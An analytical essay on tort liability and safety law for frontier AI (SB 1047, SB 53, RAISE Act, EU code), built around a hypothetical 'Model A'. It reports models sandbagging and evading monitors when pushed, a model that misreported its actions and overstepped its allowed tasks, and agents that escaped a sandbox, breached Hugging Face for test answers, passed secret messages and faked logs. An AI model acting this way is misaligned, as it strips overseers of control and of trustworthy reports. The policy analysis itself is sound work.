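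Comparing a developer's safeguards with its competitors' would have been difficult. Developers could redact their published protocols, so Model A's developer might not have known how its rivals monitored their customers until a lawsuit forced those rivals to reveal it. The developer of the most powerful model would have had no close comparison.

The factor on investigating risks dealt with a more serious problem, which is that the prospect of liability, as Ramakrishnan warns, discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. If tests showed that Model A might be able to attack a power grid, the hospital's lawyers would ask for the test report first. Under section 22606(b), the developer would at least have got credit for commissioning the tests, and a company that avoided testing would have looked worse. Developers would still have had an incentive to avoid testing, because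 the same report would help to prove that the attack was foreseeable.

The bill also required developers to consider industry best practices and applicable guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), California's Government Operations Agency and other reputable standard-setting organizations. The April 2024 version had required them to *implement* a wide range of such guidance, a much heavier duty. Under the final text, Model A's developer could have rejected official advice to use outside testers if, for example, it could not find any it trusted with the model's weights, though it would have been wise to record that reason. A company that had never read the advice would have broken the rule even if its own methods were just as good.

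### Why following the industry is not a defense

In March 1928, a storm sank two of the coal barges that the *T.J. Hooper* and another tug were towing up the Atlantic coast. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their masters missed weather forecasts that led other tugs to take shelter. Most tug companies did not supply radios at the time, and the owners argued that they had followed normal practice in their business.

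Hand also wrote the opinion in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), which held tugs liable for lacking radios even though the industry had not generally adopted them. Radios were cheap and reliable, and Hand reasoned that courts must decide what reasonable care requires because a whole industry might be too slow to adopt a useful device. Some precautions, he wrote, are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

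Common practice is still useful evidence, though it doesn't settle the matter. If none of Model A's competitors checks the identity of customers who want security features, that suggests such checks may be expensive, ineffective or unpopular. If all of them do, the developer can hardly claim that the checks are impractical. Hand himself was not entirely consistent about how much custom should count. In *Carroll Towing*, he cited an 1843 ruling that held a schooner's owners liable for leaving nobody aboard, although that was the local custom. But he left open whether custom should decide the case if New York's barge crews normally went ashore at night.

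Courts give custom much more weight in medical malpractice cases, where a doctor who follows accepted professional practice usually wins. AI developers might argue that they deserve the same treatment because jurors don't understand model evaluations. The analogy is weak at present because medicine has licensing, long training and a large body of research on what works, while the methods for testing frontier models are still changing.

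Following industry practice also offers a company less protection when the industry is small. Thousands of doctors can form a custom more or less independently, but only a handful of companies build the most powerful models, and they compete fiercely. GovAI's *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* acknowledges that best practices are emerging but warns that one company's irresponsible practices could weaken its competitors' incentives to be careful. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development, a precaution that plaintiffs suing its rivals could otherwise have cited as an example. If courts treated industry practice as a complete defense, the companies could together lower the legal standard without agreeing to.

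### Is "reasonable" too vague?

Critics object that a company cannot obey a standard if it learns what the standard requires only after a jury has applied it. Two careful developers could look at Model A's inconclusive tests and disagree about whether account monitoring was enough. If a city later lost its power, a jury could punish the one that had guessed wrong. Governor Hochul made a similar complaint about New York's original RAISE Act. Faced with this uncertainty, a company might withhold a useful model, or spend money on paperwork that would look good in court instead of on better security.

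The objection is strongest when a judge has to order a company to act. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), an appeals court threw out an order requiring a medical laboratory to set up a reasonable data-security program, because the order did not identify the specific conduct the laboratory had to stop. An order requiring Model A's developer to "use reasonable safeguards" could be thrown out for the same reason. But an order to check the identity of every customer with access to the security features would be clear enough to enforce.

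The usual reply is that fixed rules go out of date faster than standards. For years, many organizations made their staff change passwords every few months. In 2017, NIST advised against this, partly because people forced to change their passwords tend to choose weak and predictable ones. A statute requiring the changes would have kept requiring them until the legislature amended it, whereas a duty to use reasonable security could change with the evidence. A small detail of SB 1047 also went out of date. Its final text would have required developers to consider guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, which the federal government renamed less than a year after the veto.

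Precise rules are also easier to game. If a law set a fixed refusal test, like the one in China's 2024 document, and published the questions, a developer could train Model A to recognize them.

This is a good argument against writing technical details into a statute, but it doesn't justify leaving companies without guidance. Data-security law has some intermediate solutions. In 2016, California's attorney general named 20 security controls and took the position that an organization lacked reasonable security if it didn't implement every control that applied to it. Ohio gives companies a defense to some data-breach lawsuits if their security programs reasonably conform to a recognized framework, such as NIST's. An agency can update such a list more easily than a legislature can amend a law. Voluntary assessments by the verification organizations in California's SB 813 might eventually help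 courts in a similar way.

Standards also become clearer as courts decide cases. Data breaches are common, so lawyers have many decisions and settlements to learn from. But a standard for preventing catastrophes from frontier AI should not depend on a series of catastrophes to make it clear. For related reasons, Ramakrishnan, who defends negligence as the main basis for AI liability, concludes that lawsuits after the event are not enough and that government bodies or neutral experts must check developers' work beforehand.

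Lawmakers could also avoid much of the argument about reasonableness by adopting strict liability, under which a developer pays for certain harms even if it was careful. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* criticizes current law for requiring proof of negligence. Under strict liability, the hospital would not have to identify a safeguard that Model A lacked. But the developer would also have to pay for attacks that no sensible precaution could have prevented, which might discourage it from releasing a model that did far more good than harm.

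Ramakrishnan suggests a compromise for cases when a model itself behaves like a criminal or clearly violates legitimate expectations of safety. The injured person could take the case to a jury without further proof that the developer had been careless, though the jury could still find for the developer. If Model A attacked the grid without anyone telling it to, the hospital could rely on that behavior instead of searching the developer's records for a mistake. The proposal would help less if human hackers had directed the attack and the model had only answered their questions.

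### Has a court applied the standard to a frontier model?

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether the developer of a frontier model took reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. Judges have begun to hear lawsuits over chatbots, but have mostly addressed preliminary questions.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal case in Florida, came closest to testing the safety of a chatbot's design. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* reports that the judge let claims about defective design and failure to warn proceed in May 2025, but the parties settled before the court reached the merits. The ruling established only that the allegations, if true, could support a claim, not that the company did anything wrong.

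In February 2026, a San Francisco court coordinated 12 cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). The plaintiffs allege, among other things, that ChatGPT encouraged suicidal thoughts and that OpenAI rushed it to market without adequate safety testing. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that four of the eight cases in the original motion also rely on "negligence per se", a doctrine that lets a plaintiff use the violation of a safety law to establish carelessness. Those four cases mainly cite California's law against aiding a suicide.

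Lawyers could try the same theory with SB 53. If Model A's developer broke the release rule in its own framework, the hospital could argue that the developer had violated a statute meant to protect the public and that the court should presume negligence. The developer would answer that the Legislature wrote only the duty to follow a framework, and that the developer itself wrote the rule it broke. Neither side could point to a ruling on that question.

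In April 2026, a federal judge allowed another lawsuit against OpenAI to continue, but the ruling concerned whether the case could run alongside a related one in state court, as Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* shows. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits accusing OpenAI of negligence. Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026) reports that Oregon's complaint, filed on November 17, also includes a negligence claim. On November 25, OpenAI was still asking the Florida court to dismiss the claims over the university shooting, according to Mathur-Ashton's *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (2026).

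Juries have gone further in cases about social media. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Design to Prevent Youth Mental Health Harms* (2026) describes two verdicts from March 2026. In one, a California jury held Meta and Google liable for a young woman's depression after finding that they had not adequately warned Instagram and YouTube users. The article predicts appeals and describes litigation as slow, retrospective and specific to each case.

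A verdict in one of the ChatGPT cases could show Model A's developer how a jury regards rushed testing or ignored warnings. It would be less useful for deciding how much to spend on protecting a power grid, because those cases concern past conversations and harm people have already suffered, while the developer has to use inconclusive tests to judge an attack that may never happen.

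## What evidence can support a safety determination?

To defend releasing Model A, its developer needs evidence that the model lacks the dangerous capability or that safeguards contain it. The April 2024 version of SB 1047 accepted only the first kind of evidence for a positive safety determination, while the EU's voluntary code accepts either.

### Showing that a model cannot do something

A refusal shows only that a model won't help, so a developer that argues its model can't help with an attack has to test the model without its safeguards. Model A's testers would need fine-tuned versions that no longer refuse, hacking tools, and enough time to learn how to get the model to perform at its best. They should then compare their progress with that of people attempting the same attack without the model.

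The most convincing evidence of safety would be Model A failing at an easy step. If it can't break into an office computer with out-of-date software, even with an expert guiding it, it almost certainly can't take over a utility's pumps. Getting stuck after reaching the control network is much less reassuring, because a better tool or another week's work might get it past that point.

A single successful attack proves that a model has a capability, but a failed one may show only that the testers didn't try hard enough. In 2025, the evaluation group METR said it had little time to test OpenAI's o3 model. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as saying that more "elicitation", the work of drawing out a model's abilities, could produce higher scores, and warning that capability tests before release are not enough to manage risk. Models may also behave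 differently when they recognize a test.

Zvi argues in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that testers cannot find everything that internet users will find after release, so a developer must lower its thresholds to allow for what the tests missed. The EU's code has a similar safety margin. Suppose an attack on a water utility has six steps and Model A completes two. Its developer might treat a model as dangerous once it completes three, well before it could carry out the whole attack.

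The right margin depends on how much the tests understate the model's ability, which testers can partly measure. If an extra month of work took Model A from two steps to four, its real limit could be higher still. If the month added nothing, a smaller margin would be easier to defend. But nobody can calculate how much margin to leave for future techniques.

### Showing that safeguards hold

To argue that safeguards contain the danger, the developer has to test the whole service as customers will use it, including the model's refusals, the account monitoring and the staff who respond to alerts. The testers should know how these measures work and try to get around them. They might use jailbreaks, spread a harmful task over several innocent-looking conversations, or open new accounts when the developer closes the old ones. The results apply only to the method of release the developer tested.

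Developers usually combine several layers of protection, but multiplying the layers' failure rates can understate how many harmful requests get through. If refusals miss 8 percent of harmful requests and a separate filter misses 10 percent, only 0.8 percent will get through both if the filter works as well on the requests that got past the refusals as it does on the rest. But an attacker who disguises a harmful request as routine maintenance may get past both layers.

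### How much do 3,000 clean trials prove?

Suppose testers make 3,000 attempts to get help with an attack from Model A, and the safeguards stop every one. The true failure rate could still be above zero, because a rare failure might not have come up. If the safeguards fail with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which such a run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

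(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small values of p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the bound is 3/3,000, so the testers can't exclude a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

Whether a failure rate of one in 1,000 is low enough depends on how many attempts people make. If criminals made 50,000 attempts in a year, about 50 would get through. Testers would need 3 million trials without a failure to lower the upper bound on the failure rate to one in a million. Automated tests might reach that number, but a realistic attack on a replica of a utility's network takes specialists weeks. Even 30 such trials would be a lot, and 30 without a failure would leave a bound of about 10 percent.

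### Why real use is different

The bound holds only if the trials are independent and representative of real use. Testers might get to 3,000 trials by rewording 30 kinds of attack 100 times each. If the wording rarely affects the outcome, they have effectively run about 30 trials. Real attempts aren't independent either, because once one attacker finds a jailbreak, others can copy it. The failure rate could then rise within a day from close to zero to close to 100 percent for people who find the jailbreak online.

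Attackers also look for whatever the testers missed. A developer that finds a jailbreak, fixes it and runs the test again may get a perfect score, but that score is weak evidence that the model will resist a new jailbreak.

Even honest users do things that tests don't cover. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited internal use, a model trained for long tasks failed in ways that the existing pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

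Anthropic made a related criticism in a paper of November 13, 2026. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued that refusal rates and single-prompt tests may not reveal how models behave in real situations. For example, a hacker might ask Model A for help repairing a pump controller and wait until the twentieth message to ask how to disable one. A single-prompt test would miss the later request.

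Developers can make tests of ordinary use more realistic by basing them on real work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary of the evidence for its GPT-6 Astra model, reports a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers can't test for attacks on power grids in the same way, because none of them has a comparable sample of such attacks.

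### How OpenAI justified releasing GPT-6 Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

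OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, even though it had only preliminary results. It treated uncertainty about whether the model had dangerous capabilities much like confirmation that it did, as the exclusion test in the April 2024 version of SB 1047 would have done.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026) states that the Astra model had reached the Critical level. Astra scored 100 percent on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser and, starting from an ordinary user's account, gained full control of a hardened operating system.

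OpenAI could no longer argue that the model lacked dangerous capabilities, so it relied on safeguards. It judged the remaining risk low enough for release, concluding that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm." In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. This is a large improvement, but an attacker who could try 20 unrelated jailbreaks, each with an 8.5 percent chance of working, would succeed at least once about 83 percent of the time (1 − 0.915^20).

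The test requests were jailbreaks, so 8.5 percent is not the failure rate for customers in general. The calculation also covers only one layer of protection. In addition, OpenAI uses automated classifiers to detect misuse and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. It released Astra on September 3 but planned to limit access for advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first, then extend it to more defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue.

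The evidence on whether Astra might attack something without a malicious user is harder to interpret. OpenAI gave Sol and Astra very difficult hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol tried this in 56 percent of the tests and Astra in none. But the announcement doesn't give the number of tests, so readers can't calculate the 3/n bound on Astra's rate.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, got a less favorable result. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in the institute's simulations Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorized supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software or suppliers it depends on. Both results could be correct because the scenarios were different, which shows how risky it is to generalize from one kind of test to a model's behavior everywhere.

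OpenAI also disclosed a problem with the monitoring that is supposed to catch such behavior. It acknowledges that Astra's written reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected. This does not show that Astra does so unprompted, and OpenAI's other tests found it less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions. But a low score or a clean monitoring log is less reassuring than it would be for a model that couldn't hide what it was doing.

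Soon after Astra's release, OpenAI updated some of its alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and added Astra's results on the new versions, according to the September 22 entry in the system card's change log (OpenAI, 2026). Updating weak tests is good practice, but OpenAI had already decided to release Astra using the old ones.

### Anthropic's two thresholds

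Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 found that the model had reached the company's CB-1 threshold, which covers known types of chemical and biological weapons, but not the higher CB-2 threshold, which covers novel ones.

The wording of a threshold can matter as much as the tests. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record of changes to Anthropic's policy, reports that the CB-2 threshold once referred to assisting expert-backed teams with moderate resources. It now requires a model to be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification. But on a plain reading, a model that gave a competent team substantial help might meet the old description but not the new one.

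Anthropic had also found that an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, met the CB-1 threshold but not CB-2. According to the news site gentic.news, the company applied protective measures for both anyway. This is a sensible safety margin, because the safeguards are already in place if the CB-2 finding is wrong. The site also argues that thresholds set at the end of a dangerous process make companies more likely to conclude that a model hasn't crossed them, and it suggests intermediate warning levels.

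Anthropic relied partly on a comparison with Claude Fable 5 to assess another model, Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 shows no new worrying alignment properties. This resembles the comparison shortcut in early versions of SB 1047 and has the same weakness, because any mistake about Fable 5 could carry over to Opus 5.

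### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it was allowed to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Mint, OpenAI had to choose between making the model more persistent on hard tasks and keeping it from taking unauthorized actions.

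Holding back a model takes much less evidence than clearing one. A few well-documented cases of a model misreporting its actions can establish a problem, but even thousands of honest reports can't rule one out. These news reports don't give the passing score, so outsiders can't tell how far short of it GPT-6.1 Astra fell.

The decision was also not a finding of catastrophic risk. According to Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described it as part of the normal course of business because the model would not have been good for users. Zvi also quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the company hopes to train the same base model further and use it for future versions.

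### Safety cases

A developer can combine its evidence in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk.

The main claim for Model A might be that offering it through monitored servers poses no unacceptable risk of an attack on infrastructure. The developer could support this by claiming that refusals stop most attackers, monitoring detects the rest, staff close those attackers' accounts in time, and nobody can steal the weights. It would then give evidence for each claim and describe what would disprove it. If staff usually took two days to close an account and an attack took one, a reader could see that the argument failed however good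 the refusals were, which a list of test scores would not reveal.

In 2024, Anthropic published sketches of safety cases for AI. It thought that a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety was probably infeasible, but that a safety case should ideally put a limit on the probability of catastrophe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

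Safety cases in those industries are not always rigorous either. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe. A company that has already announced a launch date could easily make the same mistake.

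### What outside evaluators can check

An outside evaluator can check whether a developer ran the tests it describes, repeat some of them, and look for results the developer left out. How much it can check depends on its access. OpenAI arranged outside tests of GPT-5's deception, laboratory planning, hacking and autonomy on long tasks. But GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) points out that outsiders have mostly tested models through external interfaces before deployment, while the risks also depend on how companies use and govern models internally.

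For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to confidential information about how they used and monitored AI. The companies then decided which of their confidential information METR could disclose, so readers could not check all the evidence.

The next step was to place evaluators inside a company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's terms, under which a team of six will work within OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee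 only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Zvi welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of Altman's pledge in September to give evaluators employee-level access. The restriction on what employees tell evaluators matters. If an engineer told Apollo that OpenAI had cut a test short, and no surviving record showed it, OpenAI could decline to confirm the story. Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited its conclusions, so readers would at least know there was a gap.

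Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that developers should be able to make about whether a model would secretly undermine their control:

- training did not reward such behavior;
- strong tests found no tendency toward it;
- the model never attempted it during internal use;
- monitors would detect reasoning about it.

With enough access, evaluators can check the first claim against the training records and the second by rerunning tests. They can also search logs for attempts during internal use, but finding none is reassuring only if monitors would have detected them. OpenAI's own tests cast doubt on whether they would, since Astra could sometimes evade monitors when testers pushed it to. Evaluators can also show that a judgement about risk is badly supported, but better access doesn't settle how much risk the public should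 accept.

### Can a developer still "reasonably exclude" a dangerous capability?

At least for cyberattacks, a safety determination for the most capable models of late 2026 can't be based on evidence that they lack dangerous capabilities. OpenAI gives two of its models, including GPT-6 Cyber, a Critical cybersecurity rating. Its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla classified as high severity, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

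OpenAI's Critical level and a hazardous capability under the April 2024 version of SB 1047 are different standards, but if a model can break into many well-protected systems by itself, a careful developer could hardly rule out $500 million in damage from attacks on critical infrastructure. One hazardous capability would have been enough to prevent a positive determination, so reassuring results in biology would not have helped. The biology results are also mixed, and because the bill covered more than novel weapons, falling short of only CB-2 would not have satisfied it.

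"Reasonably exclude" doesn't require absolute certainty, so a developer might be able to meet that standard for a weaker model that kept failing at easy steps despite months of serious effort. A developer can't meet it once tests have produced working attacks. Developers of the strongest models have to rely on their safeguards instead, which means keeping control of access and testing again as attackers learn.

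Model A is a closer case because its tests were inconclusive. If its testers had three more months and better tools and still could not get it past a utility's office network, its developer might honestly be able to rule out the capability. The developer could not rule it out if Model A reached the pumps even once.

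## Do the duties cover known risks and risks found later?

Testers can only look for dangers that somebody has thought of. California's SB 53, which is in force, covers a short list of dangers and leaves out others, even if the developer finds them before release. The EU's voluntary code of practice requires developers to look for dangers beyond its own list and to keep looking after release. The vetoed SB 1047 would also have required some of this.

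Suppose Model A turned out to be dangerous in one of these ways:

- The law lists the danger. For example, Model A can attack a power grid by itself.
- The developer finds an unlisted danger in testing. Model A can tell saboteurs where to damage a dam so that it collapses, without any hacking.
- An earlier model had the same fault. The developer's previous model sometimes deleted records of its own actions, and Model A may do so too.
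- Nobody foresaw the danger. After release, thousands of copies of Model A working for different electricity companies respond to the same false weather alert by shutting down power stations, and 60 people die in the blackout.

| Text and status | Listed danger | Unlisted danger found in testing | Fault known from an earlier model | Danger nobody foresaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, version of April 8, 2024 (bill, later amended) | Covered | Covered if comparably severe | Covered if it could lead to a covered harm | Periodic review of safeguards; incident reports |
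| SB 1047, final text (vetoed) | Covered | Covered if comparably severe | Covered if it could lead to a covered harm | Yearly review of safeguards; incident reports; continuing ban on unreasonable risk |
| SB 53 (in force) | Framework must address it | Not covered | Framework must address it if it could lead to a listed harm | Yearly review of the framework; reports of some incidents |
| Amended RAISE Act (effective January 1, 2027) | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53, with faster reports |
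| EU AI Act (in force) with the Code of Practice (voluntary) | Developer must assess and mitigate it | Developer must assess and mitigate it if the risk is systemic | Developer must take it into account | Monitoring, incident reports and new assessments |

### Open and closed lists

Staff of the California Assembly described the purpose of SB 1047 as preventing catastrophes from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". A fixed list of dangers would have served that purpose poorly. The April 8, 2024 text covered weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous crimes, and had a catch-all for "other threats to public safety and security" of comparable severity. The final text had a similar clause for "other grave harms".

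Both clauses would probably have covered the dam, since its collapse could kill as many people as a chemical weapon. But neither text defined "comparable" or "mass casualties", so a developer could have argued that the clauses didn't cover a small dam above a few farms.

The final text's exclusion for publicly accessible information could also have applied to the dam. If a public engineering report already explained the dam's weak points, the developer could have disregarded Model A's explanation of them. A danger that counted at release would also have stopped counting once somebody else published the same information. But the exclusion covered only information, so it would not have applied if Model A opened the dam's gates by itself, even if instructions for doing so were on the internet.

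SB 53 has no catch-all provision. The dam sabotage falls outside its definition of catastrophic risk because the saboteurs do the damage themselves and use none of the listed weapons. Model A's developer could therefore discover the danger in testing and release the model without mentioning it in the transparency report. The amended RAISE Act has the same gap.

SB 53 also limits catastrophic risk to a "foreseeable and material risk". Courts usually take "foreseeable" to mean what a reasonable company could have anticipated, so a risk should still count as foreseeable if the developer missed it but a reasonable company could have anticipated it. The definition excludes dangers that no reasonable company could have anticipated, regardless of how many deaths they cause.

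In the EU, a developer that has signed the Code would have to assess the dam risk. The Code names four risks, but signatories must also look for others. ALLAI gives major accidents and threats to critical sectors as examples of risks they should consider. Signatories must gather information about past incidents too, so Model A's developer could not ignore the missing records from its previous model.

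### Duties after release

The April 2024 version of SB 1047 would have required developers to re-evaluate their safeguards "periodically", so that neither the model nor its users could remove or bypass them. The final text required an annual re-evaluation. That would have been easier to enforce, but if hackers defeated Model A's monitoring a month after a review, the next review might have been 11 months away.

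Another change in wording would have mattered more. The April bill required developers to refrain from "initiating" public use of a dangerous model, which describes a one-time decision. In the final text, the California Legislature prohibited developers from making a model available if it posed an unreasonable risk. A developer that still offers a model through its servers is making it available, so the ban would most naturally have applied for as long as the model was offered. If Model A's developer had learned of the dam in month six, it might have had to add a safeguard or withdraw the model.

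SB 53 has no such rule. A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and describe "any criteria that trigger updates", but it can apparently choose to have none. No provision expressly requires the developer to correct its transparency report when a later test contradicts the report.

The duty to report incidents therefore matters most after release.

| Text and status | What the developer must report | Deadline |
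|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text (vetoed) | Unrequested autonomous behavior, stolen or escaped weights, failed controls or misuse, if the event demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm | 72 hours |
| SB 53 (in force) | Death or injury from tampering with or stealing weights, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer by the model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
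| Amended RAISE Act (effective January 1, 2027) | As in SB 53 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

SB 1047 would have covered near misses, whereas SB 53 mostly requires somebody to be hurt first. Even then, the developer may not have to report the incident. It could argue that the blackout that killed 60 people did not result from a catastrophic risk, since nobody could have foreseen it. And because SB 53 doesn't define "loss of control", the developer could argue that it never lost control of Model A, since the electricity companies had told the model to manage their power stations. It would be strange if these arguments meant that the deadliest accident in the history of AI did not have to be reported.

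New York's deadline is shorter. The 72 hours start when a developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, and Davis Wright Tremaine points out that this can happen before the developer is certain.

Signatories of the EU's code must search for incidents as well as report them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), they must follow media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other companies a clear way to report problems. After the first report, they must send an update every four weeks until they resolve the incident, then a final report within 60 days. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, adds that signatories must repeat the code's full risk process before they significantly update a model.

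### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well some of its models could hack with their usual safety filters switched off. AI agents running on the models escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's AI-assisted monitoring first detected the attack. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) says OpenAI did not learn that its models were involved until after Hugging Face disclosed the breach.

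A state official told a California Assembly hearing on August 10 that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Nobody had died or been physically injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The only remaining ground for a report was the deception clause, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

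SB 53's exclusion for evaluations covers only deception, and only in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstates the exclusion when it says that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not to see whether the models would deceive OpenAI.

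METR later found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, and published this in late August, after the official had spoken. OpenAI arguably should have reported the incident once it knew about the faked logs, though the company could reply that the agents wanted test answers and had not made a catastrophe materially more likely. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI has since asked the state to strengthen SB 53.

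Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He is probably right about reporting, if the models were above the bill's thresholds. The agents did things nobody had asked them to do, and OpenAI's controls failed. The bill had no exception for evaluations, but OpenAI could have disputed that the breach demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

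SB 1047 would not necessarily have prevented the attack. The bill would have required OpenAI to have a way to shut the models down, but that is of little use to a company that doesn't know its models have escaped. A yearly audit might have helped more if the auditor had examined how OpenAI isolated its tests.

European law may also have a gap. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, by the European policy think tank cep, notes that Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes testing before a model is placed on the market, while the duty to report serious incidents applies to providers of models already on the market. It therefore finds no clear duty to report the breach. But KQED reports that one of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol and describes only the other, more capable one as "pre-release". If OpenAI was already offering Sol in the EU, the exclusion would not cover Sol, and OpenAI might have had to report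 Sol's part in the attack.

IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* notes that US federal law does not require companies to report on internal models or incidents, and recommends that policymakers govern internal deployment.

### Internal use and testing

Release conditions alone would not have covered the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI was testing the models, not releasing them. The final SB 1047 applied its release conditions to any use of a model "not exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of that model or to legal compliance. For example, the developer would have had to assess Model A and put safeguards in place before ten engineers could use it to help write the company's payroll software.

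An evaluation was exempt from those conditions only if it was "reasonable". The attorney general could have argued that a hacking test with weak isolation and the safety filters off was unreasonable. Even a reasonable test would have been subject to the duties that began before training, including cybersecurity protections and reasonable care to prevent unreasonable risks.

The April 2024 version depended on "commercial, public, or widespread use". A company-wide rollout of Model A might have counted as widespread, but use by the ten engineers would not have.

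SB 53 requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it reviews risks and safeguards before deciding to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". The law doesn't define "extensively". Ten engineers using a model to write payroll software would hardly qualify, but using it to run every server in the company might, if the word refers to what the model controls and not just to how many people use it.

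The framework must also cover catastrophic risk from any internal use, including the risk that a model will get around oversight. The developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. In New York, the developer and the state must agree on any different schedule. Neither law lets an official stop internal use because a summary is alarming.

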